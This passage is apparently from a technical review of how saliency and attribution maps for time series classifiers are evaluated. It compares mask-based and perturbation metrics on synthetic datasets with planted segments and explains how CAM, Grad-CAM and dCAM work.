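Common replacement values are constants and Gaussian noise. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses both, and bases them either on the values at the same time point or on the data as a whole. The choice of replacement can determine how much the attribution methods' scores differ. Serramazza and colleagues used synthetic series with eight channels and 500 time points, in which two random channels contained faster waves for 100 time points. When they replaced values with standard Gaussian noise, all four classifiers ended up predicting the same class for every series, and the attribution methods scored almost identically. The scores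 differed more when they used zeros or averages.

The perturbation test and the mask ranked the methods differently. On one network, dCAM, a variant of CAM for series with several channels, had an average precision of 0.40 against the mask, compared with 0.15 for the next best method and 0.05 for random scores. In the perturbation test, dCAM got 0.393, random scores got 0.391, and feature ablation came first with 0.667. Feature ablation scores an input by replacing it and measuring the change in output, which is nearly what the test itself does, so the test may favour it. On a second perturbation score that also uses the lowest-ranked cells, dCAM came first.

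In 2025, a year after these results, Šimić and colleagues compared 23 ways of perturbing a series, using twelve attribution methods and five network architectures. They found that no perturbation method was best for every network and dataset, and they recommend using several.

Some perturbation scores also depend on how confident the network is. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) used a score called AOPCR, which tracks how far the class score falls as the highest-ranked points are removed in blocks of 5%, up to half the series. The paper also introduced MILLET, a network that scores each time point as part of its prediction. *SEA-Net* (Rehman and Mondal, 2026) retrained MILLET on 500 synthetic series with planted windows, once with a short training schedule of its own and once with MILLET's original schedule of 1,500 epochs.

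The longer schedule improved AOPCR from 2.5 to 12.1, but NDCG@n, which compares the ranking with the planted window, fell from 0.68 to 0.64. Rehman and Mondal explain that AOPCR uses the raw class score, which has no fixed scale. Longer training makes the network more confident, so every removal lowers the score more, even if the ranking hasn't improved. They had only four runs of the short schedule and two of the long one, so the small decline in NDCG@n is uncertain, but the increase in AOPCR is far larger than the variation between runs. The degradation score avoids this particular problem because it uses probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

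A poor perturbation result is hard to interpret without a mask. When Arends and colleagues perturbed 30% of each ECG, the networks' AUROC fell to about 0.50 for points selected using SmoothGrad, a gradient method, to 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, and only to 0.92 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong parts. But a heartbeat repeats about ten times in ten seconds, and a coarse map may concentrate the damage on a few beats and leave others intact, while scattered points could damage every beat. In that case, the test would partly measure how spread out the highlighted points are.

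### Two tests of the same maps

Planted segments let researchers grade the same maps both ways. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, a 2025 study led by Baer, did this on eight datasets. Each used one of the study's four patterns, and class 1 had either twice the amplitude of class 0 or a planted window twice as long. Each dataset had 1,000 training series and 300 test series, all with 150 time points.

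The team trained ResNet and InceptionTime on each dataset. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and measures the change in output. None of these is CAM, SHAP or an attention weight, so the study provides more evidence about the metrics than about those three methods. The team used corrected AUC-PR as the mask metric and the degradation score as the perturbation metric. For the degradation score, they replaced as many points as had been planted, using either zeros or Gaussian noise.

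Corrected AUC-PR was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The rank correlation between the two metrics across series, within each class and dataset, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A series whose map matched the mask well was hardly more likely than any other to do well in the perturbation test.

The team concludes that the mask metric measures whether a map finds the planted segment, while the perturbation metric measures how sensitive the network is to changes in the highlighted points. They therefore argue that perturbation results cannot reliably replace a mask. Class 1 also scored better on the mask metric, so they take the difference between classes to be real rather than a side effect of perturbation.

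That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't explain why the classes trade places. The detailed results show that this happened mainly on ResNet. If the two datasets with level shifts are set aside, the average degradation score was higher for class 0 in all six remaining datasets on ResNet, but in only two on InceptionTime. In one of those two, InceptionTime was the network that classified just 72% of series correctly. The dataset with sine waves of different amplitudes is the clearest case, because both networks were almost always right. Averaged over the attribution methods and replacement values, the results were:

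| Metric | ResNet, class 0 | ResNet, class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 | InceptionTime, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected AUC-PR | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Degradation score | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

On InceptionTime, the maps for class 1 score better on both metrics. On ResNet, the degradation score for class 1 is close to zero even though the maps fit the mask better. One possible reason is that ResNet tends to predict class 1 when its input is altered, much as the classifiers of Serramazza and colleagues all shifted to one class under noise. The probability of class 1 would then stay high in both runs, and the gap between them would be small however good the map was. If so, the reversal reflects ResNet's response to unfamiliar input more than the quality of its maps. Separate curves for the two runs would show whether this happened.

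The weak correlations also call for caution. They compare series within a class, which differ only in noise and window position. With so little real variation in map quality, even two metrics that rank the same method first could correlate weakly.

The two metrics also rank the methods differently here. Averaged over the same six datasets, plain gradients scored highest on the mask metric, corrected AUC-PR, with 0.32, compared with 0.31 for integrated gradients and 0.29 for occlusion. They scored lowest on the perturbation metric, the degradation score, with 0.19, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients and 0.24 for occlusion. The AUC-PR differences are too small to name a winner, but a researcher who used only the degradation score would have had good reason to reject plain gradients.

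### Level shifts and their edges

Level shifts behaved differently from the other patterns. When the shift lasted 30 time points in class 0 and 60 in class 1, corrected AUC-PR averaged only about 0.09 for class 0 and 0.01 for class 1. This was the only dataset where class 0 scored higher on the mask metric. The team suggests that the methods highlight only the jumps at either end of the shift, which would explain the low scores.

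It would also explain why the longer shift did worse. Suppose a map gives its six highest scores to the three planted points at each end and ranks the other 144 points at random. Its corrected AUC-PR would be roughly 0.3 for a 30-point shift and 0.2 for a 60-point one, because the same six points cover a smaller fraction of the mask.

But edges cannot explain all the results. On ResNet, plain gradients scored 0.48 for the 60-point shift, which is too high for a map that marks only the ends of the plateau. Integrated gradients scored −0.10 on the same series with both ResNet and InceptionTime. These scores are worse than random, which is possible only if the map ranks much of the plateau below the background.

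A network that classifies series by their background could produce such maps. The team standardised the data before training and noted that a zero then equals a series' mean, which suggests that they rescaled each series separately. As in the earlier plateau example, the background would then differ between the classes, averaging about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. That difference is easily large enough to separate the classes when averaged over the 90 or more background points in each series. The paper acknowledges that networks may learn from subtle patterns nobody designed. Repeating the test without the rescaling would show whether the low scores come from edges or from this background difference.

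## Checking what the classifier learned

The poor maps for level shifts could come from the attribution methods or from networks that classified the series by their background, and the mask alone cannot show which. A few simple checks can, and they should come before any scoring of maps: testing the network on new series, training a linear classifier on the same data, and measuring the network's accuracy with the planted segment removed and on the segment alone. Each check should be repeated on networks trained from different random seeds.

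### What accuracy on new series proves

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, worked out when accuracy proves that a model uses a planted feature. They took photographs and texts with two classes, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A model that relies only on the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most p* = max(r, 1 − r). Next, they planted a feature that depended on the new label, such as a watermark on one class. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must be using the planted feature.

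Synthetic series with the same background process in both classes don't need label flipping, because a classifier can only reach 50% accuracy from the background alone. But flipping would let an experimenter use real recordings as the background. With r = 0.5, the heartbeats in an ECG are unrelated to its new label, so only a planted pattern can raise accuracy above chance.

On a finite test set, a network can also beat the bound by luck. Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to put an upper limit on the probability of this. For a bound of 50% and 100 test series, the chance of 72 or more correct answers is about 1 in 160,000. If the background is clean, even a mediocre accuracy of 72% is therefore strong evidence that the network uses the segment, but it doesn't show how much of the segment it uses.

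### Three informative cells give 96%

In the Gaussian datasets of Ismail and colleagues, every informative cell has the value y + ε, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up k of these cells gives ky plus noise with a standard deviation of √k, since the noise in different cells is independent. If a classifier predicts the class from the sign of the sum, it is right unless the noise pushes the sum across zero, so

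accuracy = Φ(k/√k) = Φ(√k),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is where the earlier figures of 84% for one cell, 96% for three and 99.9% for nine come from. The rule is linear, with a weight of 1 for each of the k cells and 0 for everything else. It doesn't have to recognise a shape or know which time point came first.

Accuracy above Ismail and colleagues' 95% threshold therefore does not show that a network used the whole box. A perfect test score is only slightly better evidence, because a rule based on nine cells would have an 87% chance of correctly classifying every series in a test set of 100.

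Moving the box from series to series doesn't rule out a linear solution either. A classifier can add up all N cells and reach an accuracy of Φ(k/√N), which is 98.7% with 100 informative cells among 2,000. The gradient of this rule is the same for every cell, so a faithful gradient map would be flat, and its precision would equal the prevalence.

When neighbouring values are correlated, some of the most useful cells may lie outside the box. In the autoregressive background, each value is 0.9 times the last one plus fresh noise. If 1 is added to ten consecutive points, the best linear rule gives a weight of 0.91 to the first and last of the ten, 0.01 to each of the eight between them, and −0.9 to the two points just outside. These weights follow from the definition of the process and are not a published result. The rule relies on the jumps at the two ends of the segment, and half of its large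 weights fall where the mask has zeros.

### Ridge regression against dCAM and SHAP

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear classifier on three synthetic datasets. The team generated them with Ismail and colleagues' code, using pseudo-periodic waves, Gaussian noise and an autoregressive process as backgrounds. The series had 20 channels and 100 time points, with 100 series for training and 100 for testing. The discriminative box was always in the same place and covered ten channels and ten time points, or 5% of the cells.

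The linear classifier was ridge regression, which gives each cell one weight and keeps the weights small. It ignores the order of the time points, and its weights double as its saliency map. The team compared this map with those of two attribution methods:

- dCAM, the variant of CAM for several channels, explained dResNet, a convolutional network designed to work with it.
- SHAP explained ROCKET, which runs random filters over the series and trains a linear classifier on 20,000 summary features. In one version, the team joined all channels end to end into a single long series. In the other, they trained a separate ROCKET model on each channel.

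SHAP scored blocks of ten time points, so the team averaged the dCAM and ridge maps over the same blocks. They took absolute values of all scores.

| Map and classifier | Waves: accuracy | Waves: AUC-PR | Gaussian: accuracy | Gaussian: AUC-PR | Autoregressive: accuracy | Autoregressive: AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights, ridge regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
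| SHAP, ROCKET per channel | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| SHAP, ROCKET on joined channels | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| dCAM, dResNet | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Random scores | – | 0.05 | – | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |

Ridge regression scored perfectly on both measures throughout. Its map required no extra computation, while dCAM took 50 minutes per dataset and SHAP took 3.5 hours on the joined channels and 6.2 hours channel by channel. Serramazza and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for studying time series classification or explanation methods, at least with the settings they used. They attribute this to the generator adding or subtracting a single value over consecutive time points, which a classifier for tabular data can detect.

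Ridge regression can learn 2,000 weights from 100 series because, with so few series, its weights roughly follow the difference between the class averages. On Gaussian noise, this puts the weights near 1 for informative cells and near 0 for the rest, with an error of about 0.1 either way, so the two groups hardly ever overlap. The resulting map is the same for every series, and it can score perfectly only because the box never moves.

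The table is much weaker evidence about dCAM and SHAP, because each explained a different classifier and some of those classifiers were poor. On Gaussian noise, none of the three networks and ROCKET models beat the 84% accuracy achievable from the sign of a single informative cell. They evidently failed to learn most of what was in the box, perhaps because they picked up chance patterns in the 100 training series. A map that faithfully showed what such a classifier used might well match the mask badly.

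Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in the maps' scores. Both versions of ROCKET reached 72% accuracy on Gaussian noise, yet the SHAP maps scored 0.91 for one and 0.16 for the other. On the wave dataset, all the classifiers were almost perfect, but dCAM scored only 0.63, compared with 0.99 for SHAP. This is the fairest comparison in the study, but dCAM and SHAP were still applied to different models, which may have relied on different cells.

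The team had technical reasons for these pairings. dCAM works only with networks that average their last feature maps, and the SHAP software accepted only single-channel series. Later work has removed part of the obstacle. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) applied the same SHAP software to four classifiers, including a ROCKET successor and a convolutional network taken from dCAM's code. This setup lets an experimenter change the classifier while keeping the explainer fixed.

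### The same methods on recorded exercises

Serramazza and colleagues also used two real datasets, on which ridge regression did much worse than ROCKET on joined channels. Ridge regression got 44% accuracy on vertical jumps, which have three classes, and 61% on overhead barbell presses, which have four. ROCKET got 88% and 83%. A gap this large is a sign that a task needs more than one fixed weight per cell. The box datasets had no such gap.

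Neither real dataset has a mask, so the team ran a perturbation test that measured the drop in accuracy of three other trained classifiers. For the jumps, SHAP on joined channels scored 1.00, random scores reached 0.99 and dCAM scored 0.39. The test is weak evidence about any method because random scores came within 0.01 of the best result. The team suspects that the long quiet stretch after each jump explains the high random score.

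The result for the presses was clearer, with 1.00 for SHAP, 0.33 for dCAM and 0.07 for random scores. SHAP also ranked the channels more plausibly than dCAM. Classifiers trained on a single channel did best with the elbows, at about 60%, and worst with the hips, at 36–39%. SHAP ranked the hips last, whereas dCAM ranked them first.

The paper treats this as evidence that SHAP outperforms dCAM. But one of the three classifiers in the perturbation test was another ROCKET model, the type SHAP had explained, and none was a dResNet, which dCAM had explained. The test also measured which parts of the data were useful to other classifiers, rather than which parts dResNet used. If dResNet relied on the hips, dCAM was right to highlight them.

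### How standardising each series leaks the class

Ridge regression on raw cells can show that a task is easy, but not where the class information lies. Standardising each series separately is the most likely way for that information to leak outside the planted segment, as in the earlier plateau example. This standardisation usefully stops a network from classifying series by adding up all their values, but the leak can be large enough to make the planted segment unnecessary for classification.

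Suppose every series has 100 points of noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each class A series also has a shift of 2 over 30 of those points. The figures that follow are calculated from this example, not taken from a published test.

1. The shift raises the mean of a class A series by 2 × 30/100 = 0.6.
2. Subtracting the mean therefore moves each of the other 70 points by −0.6. In class B, those points stay around 0.
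3. The shift also raises the standard deviation, to about 1.36. Dividing by it leaves the class A background with a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0 and 1 in class B.

Before the division in step 3, the average of the 70 background points differs between the classes by 0.6, while random variation in that average has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A cut-off halfway between the classes would almost never misclassify a series. A network could therefore classify almost perfectly without using any of the 30 points in the mask.

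Placing the plateau at random makes the leak harder to exploit but doesn't remove it, because a stretch of 20 points outside the plateau is still lower on average in class A.

Such a leak can't be detected from accuracy on new series, because the test set contains it too. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, both networks classified every test series correctly on the dataset whose classes had level shifts of different lengths. A leak might explain the low map scores on that dataset.

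The quickest check, which needs no network, is to compare the mean and standard deviation of the unmasked points between the classes after all rescaling. A mismatch is reason enough to rebuild the dataset, but matching values don't rule out subtler differences, such as in the correlation between neighbouring points.

### Removing the segment and keeping only the segment

Two further tests can catch traces that nobody thought to look for. In both, the experimenter replaces part of each test series with fresh background and measures the network's accuracy again. The first test replaces the planted segment, and the second replaces everything else.

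The replacement has to come after any rescaling. If the experimenter instead generates new series without the pattern and then standardises them, the pattern can no longer distort the mean. This removes the leak, so the test passes when it should fail.

| Accuracy without the segment | Accuracy with only the segment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | High | The network relies on the segment |
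| Above chance | High | The segment and the rest of the series can each identify the class |
| Above chance | Chance | The network relies on something outside the segment |
| Chance | Chance | The network needs both parts, or the altered series are too unfamiliar |

Only the first outcome justifies grading maps against the mask, and establishing it requires both tests. Zhou and colleagues give an example from image classification. Researchers in an earlier study had pasted dogs and birds onto backgrounds that always matched the class, and their network was accurate when shown only the background. They concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images, it was accurate on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone, so there was no basis for calling a map that highlighted the animals wrong.

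A stricter version of the first test trains a new network on series with their segments removed. If it beats chance on new series, the data contain a leak, whether or not the original network used it. Language researchers have long run such tests on datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news dataset, uses similar probes and argues that their success casts doubt on the benchmark rather than on the model.

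Looking at the results for each class separately helps, because a network may recognise one class only by the absence of the other's pattern, as it could in Baer's example. Replacing the first class's pattern will then change nothing. When each class's pattern has its own fixed place, Zhou and colleagues recommend grading every map against all of those places together, because the absence of a pattern is also evidence. This doesn't help when positions are random, since the places together cover the whole series.

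The experimenter can also replace each half of the segment separately. If accuracy doesn't drop when either half is replaced, the halves are redundant, so low recall shouldn't count against a map.

### When the altered series are unfamiliar

Ismail and colleagues draw replacement values from the process that generated the background, which keeps each value realistic. But if both classes have a planted pattern, the network was never trained on a series without one, and its prediction for such a series may be arbitrary. Adding some series without planted patterns to the training data would help.

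Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use time series that trace the outlines of computer-generated birds, and their training examples include birds with one or more parts missing. To find out how much a wing matters, they delete it from the picture, trace the outline again and measure the change in the model's output. They use that change as the ground truth instead of a mask fixed in advance.

Their time series classifier was weak, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.63. They argue that this doesn't matter, because the procedure measures what the model does, not whether it is right. That is an advantage over a fixed mask. However, removing one part at a time is unreliable when parts are redundant. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two inputs is enough for a prediction, removing one has no effect, so the test wrongly scores it as unimportant.

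*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) confirms that time series networks learn shortcuts based on individual points, and proposes a score that uses the network's gradients to detect them. This could be useful for real data, where nobody knows what to remove. But saliency maps are often computed from gradients too, so using gradients to decide whether a network is fit for testing saliency maps would be circular.

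### Training from several seeds

Two networks can pass every check and still use different parts of the segment, because training starts from random weights. Zhou and colleagues encountered this with beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels and changed every article in the first half of each review to "a" or "the", depending on the label. The articles in the second half were unrelated to the label.

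Their first network concentrated its attention weights on the informative articles. The team then trained it ten more times. All the networks were more than 97% accurate, but on average the informative articles got only 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. If the team had stopped after the first network, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about attention weights.

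Serramazza and colleagues trained each of their classifiers five times but explained only the most accurate one. This is a sensible way to avoid a failed training run, but it doesn't show how much the map scores would have varied between runs. An experimenter who trains networks with several seeds can run the removal tests on each, exclude those that fail, and report the spread of map scores among the rest. If CAM scores higher than SHAP by less than that spread on a handful of networks, the difference may be due to the seeds.

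## Class activation maps

CAM takes little extra computation for a network that has passed these checks, because a suitable network computes almost everything in the map while making its prediction.

### From the class score to the map

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer produces feature maps A_1, A_2 and so on, each with n positions in time. A global average pooling layer replaces each feature map with its average over time. The output layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a class with weights w_1, w_2 and so on, the score is

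z = Σ_k w_k · (1/n) Σ_t A_k(t).

The weights are the same at every position, so swapping the two sums changes nothing:

z = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_k w_k A_k(t).

The inner sum has one value per position, and those values are the class activation map:

CAM(t) = Σ_k w_k A_k(t).

The class score is therefore the average of the map over time, apart from a constant that many output layers add. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) gives the same derivation for time series.

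If a model has two feature maps, (0, 4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), with weights of 1 and −0.5, the class score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 because both maps average 1. The CAM is (−0.5, 3.5, −0.5, −0.5), which also averages 0.5. Position 2 raised the score, and the other three positions lowered it slightly.

A peak in a class activation map shows where the input raised the score of one class, but that part of the input may not separate the class from the others. Suppose the same network has a second class with weights of 1 and 0. Its map is (0, 4, 0, 0) and its score is 1, so the network predicts the second class. Both maps peak at position 2, but the peak adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between them comes entirely from the flat feature map. Subtracting the first class's map from the second's gives 0.5 at every position, which describes the decision better than either map alone.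 This difference between raising a score and separating classes matters for synthetic datasets in which both classes contain a planted pattern.

### Blur, shifted peaks and missing channels

The derivation works only if the network goes straight from average pooling to a single output layer. With another nonlinear layer in between, the score is no longer a weighted sum of the feature maps.

A CAM divides the score among positions in the last feature maps, and each position depends on a stretch of the input, called its receptive field, rather than on a single time point. According to *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* (2025), a layer with filters k positions wide adds (k − 1) times the product of the earlier layers' step sizes to the receptive field. The ResNet in that paper has a receptive field of about 200 time points. The ResNet of Boniol and colleagues has three blocks, each with filters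 of width 8, 5 and 3. If the filters move one time point at a time, its receptive field is 1 + 3 × (7 + 4 + 2) = 40 time points.

If the planted segment is 30 time points long, 69 positions in that network's last layer have receptive fields that overlap it. A map that highlighted all 69 would have a precision of 43%, even if the network used nothing outside the segment.

The peak can also be in the wrong place. A filter might respond most strongly when the edge of a plateau is at the far end of its receptive field, which would put the peak about 20 time points from the edge. Training doesn't correct this, because average pooling discards the position of the peak before the network computes its score.

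CAM's most serious limit for multivariate series is that it doesn't distinguish between channels. It gives one score per time point, so the experimenter has to copy that score to every channel to compare the map with a mask of individual channel-time cells.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not need average pooling because it replaces the output weights with gradients. The weight of feature map k is the average over time of ∂z/∂A_k(t), which measures how much the class score z changes when the feature map changes slightly at position t. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps as CAM does and sets negative values to zero.

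CAM and Grad-CAM give nearly the same map on a network with average pooling and a single output layer. The gradient is w_k/n at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM divided by n, with negative values set to zero. In the example above, the Grad-CAM map is (0, 0.875, 0, 0). *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a similar result, in which the two methods gave nearly identical maps for a network that recognises activities from people's joint movements.

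Averaging the gradients can hide evidence when the network weights positions differently. Suppose class A has its bump early and class B has it late, and the output layer computes the class A score with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four positions of one feature map. If that feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0), the class A score is 4. But the gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is zero everywhere. HiRes-CAM avoids this by multiplying each value by its own gradient, as *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) explains for images. In this example, HiRes-CAM would give (4, 0, 0, 0).

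Nonlinear layers after the feature maps cause another problem, saturation. If the score has almost stopped rising, a small change in an important feature map barely affects it, so the gradient is close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria images, notes this weakness and describes an alternative, Score-CAM, which derives its weights from the network's confidence and uses no gradients.

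Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, so the experimenter has to choose one. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) computed it at early, intermediate and late layers of networks trained on recordings of brain activity. In a ResNet with 18 convolutional layers, every layer after the tenth had zero gradients, so the last layer, which is usually recommended, would have produced an empty map. They used the tenth as their late layer instead.

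### Grad-CAM on planted square waves

In *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM on series with planted square waves. Each series had a single channel, which avoids the channel problem. One dataset had only noise as its background, another added a constant background, and a third had two planted segments per series. The team trained a convolutional network to perfect test accuracy on each dataset. The network had no global average pooling, so they could not use ordinary CAM.

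One study compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order derivatives to set its weights, with occlusion and four other gradient methods. It did not test SHAP. It used two metrics: one equivalent to relevance mass accuracy, and the share of masked points that scored no higher than they would on a flat map.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did best on both metrics on all three datasets, with Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead. Their maps were also less noisy than those of methods that take the gradient back to the input. But the edges of the segment were blurred because the network's pooling layers shorten the feature maps. Grad-CAM has to stretch its map back to the length of the series, so a score near an edge mixes values from both sides.

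On a fourth dataset, where the planted segment dropped from a constant background to zero, all the methods compared failed. Frick and colleagues explain that a filter outputs zero when its receptive field contains only zeros. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by those outputs, so it cannot highlight the segment. The outputs are exactly zero only if the filters have no bias terms.

If the classes differed only in where the drop fell, the mask itself may have been misleading, as it can be in the positional layouts. Filling in the drop and remeasuring accuracy would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the good results on the first three datasets apply to segments that stand out from the background by their size.

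### How dCAM separates the channels

The simplest way to get a score per cell is to slide the filters along each channel separately, which keeps the channels apart until the pooling layer. Boniol and colleagues call the resulting map cCAM and the matching ResNet cResNet. But this kind of network cannot detect patterns that depend on how channels relate.

MTEX-CNN, an earlier design, first processes each channel separately and then merges them in a second block. Its explanation method, MTEX-grad, applies Grad-CAM to the first block to find the relevant channels and to the second block to find the relevant time points.

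dCAM lets the filters see all channels together and works out afterwards which ones mattered, by changing their order. For a series with D channels, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the channels in a grid with D rows, each containing all the channels in a different order. With three channels, the rows are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so each channel appears once in every position.
2. Train a network whose filters cover one whole row at a time. The network's CAM then has one score per row and time point. A high score means that the filters responded to that order of channels, but not which channel was responsible.
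3. To explain a series, shuffle its channels at random, build the grid again and compute the CAM without retraining. Boniol and colleagues repeat this for 100 random orders.
4. For each channel and position, find the row in each grid that had the channel in that position, and average the scores of those rows at each time point.
5. Compute the variance of each channel's averages across positions. If moving a channel makes no difference, the variance is close to zero and the channel is unimportant.
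6. Multiply the variance by the average score of all rows at the same time point. This average approximates an ordinary CAM, so it suppresses stretches of the series that did not raise the class score.

Suppose that, at one time point, channel 1 has averages of 5, 1 and 0 in the three positions, channel 2 has 2, 2 and 2, and channel 3 has 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0. All three channels have a mean of 2. The mean is always the same for every channel because every row contains all the channels, so they can be distinguished only by their variance. The variances are about 4.67, 0 and 0.007. Multiplying them by the mean gives dCAM scores of about 9.3, 0 and 0.01, so channel 1 has by far the highest score.

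The method relies on the network still classifying a series correctly when its channels are shuffled. Boniol and colleagues found that their networks classified most shuffled series correctly. When there is no mask, they suggest treating a low share of correctly classified shuffles as a warning sign, because it usually went with a poor map, though a high share did not guarantee a good one. The channels in their synthetic data are interchangeable, so shuffling them is fairly harmless. ECG leads each have a typical shape, so a network trained on them may classify shuffled series less accurately.

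dCAM also requires a specially built network, so it cannot explain an ordinary ResNet that is already in use. The redesign doesn't seem to cost accuracy. On 23 real datasets, the dCAM version of ResNet, dResNet, had a mean accuracy of 79%, compared with 77% for the original and 75% for cResNet.

### From 10 to 100 channels

To test whether dCAM finds the right cells, Boniol and colleagues planted patterns in series built from one of two real datasets. StarLightCurves contains the brightness of stars over time, and ShapesAll contains outlines of objects converted into series. They made the background in each channel by joining random series from one class end to end, then planted series from another class of the same dataset.

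In Type 1 datasets, one class contains only background and the other has patterns at random places in two random channels. A network can recognise the second class from a single channel. In Type 2 datasets, both classes contain patterns, which occur at the same time in two channels in one class and at different times in the other, so a network has to compare channels.

The localisation scores below are uncorrected AUC-PR, averaged over 50 series. In each cell, the first number is for StarLightCurves and the second for ShapesAll. The table shows dCAM on dResNet, where it had the best average rank, though Boniol and colleagues also ran it on two other networks.

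| Type and channels | CAM (ResNet) | cCAM (cResNet) | dCAM (dResNet) | MTEX-grad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, 10 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Type 1, 20 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Type 1, 40 | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Type 1, 60 | 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.003 |
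| Type 1, 100 | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Type 2, 10 | 0.026 / 0.047 | 0.025 / 0.04 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Type 2, 20 | 0.016 / 0.013 | 0.01 / 0.013 | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Type 2, 40 | 0.007 / 0.005 | 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Type 2, 60 | 0.006 / 0.004 | 0.005 / 0.003 | 0.003 / 0.34 | 0.008 / 0.06 | 0.003 |
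| Type 2, 100 | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.002 |

These scores mean little without the accuracy of the networks behind them, averaged here over ten runs:

| Type and channels | ResNet | cResNet | dResNet | MTEX-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, 10 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Type 1, 20 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
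| Type 1, 40 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
| Type 1, 60 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.83 |
| Type 1, 100 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.70 |
| Type 2, 10 | 0.71 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Type 2, 20 | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| Type 2, 40 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
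| Type 2, 60 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Type 2, 100 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

cCAM beat dCAM nearly everywhere on Type 1, and its scores did not steadily decline as the number of channels grew. Boniol and colleagues attribute this to the task, which doesn't require comparing channels. cCAM is the simpler design and the better choice when a single channel is enough.

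On Type 1 with ten channels, ordinary CAM had AUC-PR scores of 0.07 and 0.09, which are low but close to the maximum it could reach. It gives every channel the same score at a given time point. If the two patterns don't overlap in time, only one of the ten channels is marked at each marked time point, which limits AUC-PR to about 0.10. CAM therefore located the patterns well in time. With 40 or more channels, ResNet classified at most 65% of the series correctly, so there was little for CAM to explain.

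Only dCAM was properly tested on Type 2. cResNet and MTEX-CNN were right 50–60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so their poor maps reflect the networks' failure to learn the task and can't be used to judge cCAM or MTEX-grad. With 10 and 20 channels, dResNet classified perfectly and dCAM scored between 0.43 and 0.73. With 40 channels, dResNet's accuracy fell sharply and its map scores fell too. A simpler convolutional network adapted for dCAM did better, with accuracies of 88% and 90% and map scores of 0.20 and 0.40. With 100 channels, every network was close to chance.

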